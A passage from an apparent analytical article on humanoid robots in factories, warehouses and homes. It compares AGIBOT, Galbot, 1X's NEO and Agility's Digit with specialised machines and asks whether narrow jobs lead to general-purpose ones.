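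Omdia's count for 2025 is consistent with the later statement. It lists at most a few hundred humanoids each for Tesla and Figure, and more than 5,000 shipped by each of AGIBOT and Unitree. O'Brien still called Optimus a prototype in June 2026. Tesla has not published results for Optimus on any job, so its performance can't be compared with that of a simpler machine.

### The Chinese robots that roll

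Several of the best factory results from China come from robots that don't walk. Nexithon Technologies, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, or one every 12.6 seconds. It also cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9.

The robot that Nexithon Technologies attributes to PIABOT is almost certainly AGIBOT's G2. Counterpoint reports groups of G2s on production lines at Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts, and at Longcheer Technology, which makes consumer electronics. Because the G2 has a wheeled base, its results don't support the case for legs.

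AGIBOT has used the same robot body for different products at different companies. That is closer to general-purpose work than moving totes, though it doesn't show that one robot switches between jobs. At a fixed station, two arms bolted to the floor could probably do the work just as well.

Galbot's S1 also moves on wheels. Counterpoint describes it as a two-armed robot for heavy loads and says Galbot has successfully tested robots on the production lines of the battery maker CATL. INFOX.ru reports that Galbot's pharmacy robot project with the delivery firm Meituan has moved from a pilot to regular operation.

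Fetching boxes from pharmacy shelves is useful in a small shop, and is one of the few humanoid jobs outside a factory or warehouse that has lasted beyond a trial. Some pharmacies already have storage machines that pick medicines automatically, but a wheeled robot can pick from ordinary shelves.

Nexithon Technologies also lists Aitu's sewing robots among its examples. They separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, and Xinhua reports an estimated payback of 18 months. Nexithon doesn't indicate that the robots are humanoid. Separating fabric at a sewing station requires fingers or a suitable gripper but no head or legs, so the payback estimate shouldn't count as evidence for humanoids.

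Government targets may also affect how many humanoids Chinese factories install. China's industry ministry and its regulator of state-owned assets want the capacity to deploy 10,000 by the end of 2026. A state-owned factory might therefore install robots before they save any money, so its purchases are harder to interpret than GXO's.

### Homes

Households have bought many robots but very few humanoids. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly domestic machines such as vacuum cleaners, according to LiveNews.co.nz. That is nearly 5,000 for every full-size humanoid the federation counted. These machines usually do one chore each, so their sales are a success for task-specific design.

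1X's NEO, which customers can buy or rent by the month, is the most prominent humanoid for housework. It is also the clearest case of a robot whose owner may be paying for a remote worker. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. The robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

NEO will have improved since then, but 1X has not published how much of the robot's work in customers' homes is done by operators. The subscription price can cover only a little of the operators' time.

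Unlike most humanoids at work, NEO can in principle do several jobs. But as long as operators control it, this mainly shows that its body is versatile, and a person with the same controls could probably do many of the chores with a wheeled robot. Figure's home test of Helix 2.5 is better evidence about autonomy, but it involved no paying customers.

Some companies design home robots for uses other than housework. UBTECH's new home brand, UWORLD, focuses on companionship, education and entertainment, according to Counterpoint. Sales of these models will therefore provide little evidence about how well robots do chores.

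### Whether narrow jobs lead to general ones

Humanoid makers can reply that it is unfair to expect several jobs from a robot that has only just started its first. They argue that a narrow job earns money and exposes the robot to real conditions, and that both help them build a more general robot. Agility says its work at GXO has tested how well Digit balances under loads of different weights and how well it finds and grasps totes in different lighting.

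New jobs may also be getting easier to add. Shelton (2026), a co-founder of Agility, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new application once took an engineer many months. Agility now teaches Digit new skills through teleoperation and simulation. If that takes weeks, Digit's short list of jobs reflects when the company began more than what the robot's body can do.

The claim about money is mostly untrue for Agility so far. Its 2025 sales equaled about 2% of the roughly $100 million in cash it used that year, and investors are paying for the rest. Agility raised about $465 million before expenses when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, around $155 million less than it had planned. The narrow jobs did help persuade those investors, and that may be the jobs' main financial value for now.

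The claim about training has more merit, though the amounts of data are modest. Digit's 65,000 hours come to about seven and a half years of robot time. Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters, which are not humanoid, have recorded about three times as much. Moving 100,000 totes also teaches a robot little about packing a box.

Early jobs have led to better hardware. At BMW, Figure found that its robot's forearm failed more often than any other part, because it had to fit motors, wiring and cooling into a small space. The company redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03 and removed some of the moving cables. A more durable arm makes every later job cheaper, including jobs the robot hasn't yet learned.

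But a specialised machine can improve in the same way while earning more. Stretch is already moving on to a second job, while Digit, which started paid work at GXO a year after Stretch's commercial debut, still handles totes. Both records are too short to show which type of robot will take on new jobs faster, but the humanoid's supposed advantage in switching jobs has not yet appeared.

GXO's trials with Apptronik could provide that evidence if the same Apollo robot packs boxes in the morning and sorts parcels in the afternoon with little help. But the companies plan to assess each use separately, so Apollo could pass every test without any single robot switching tasks.
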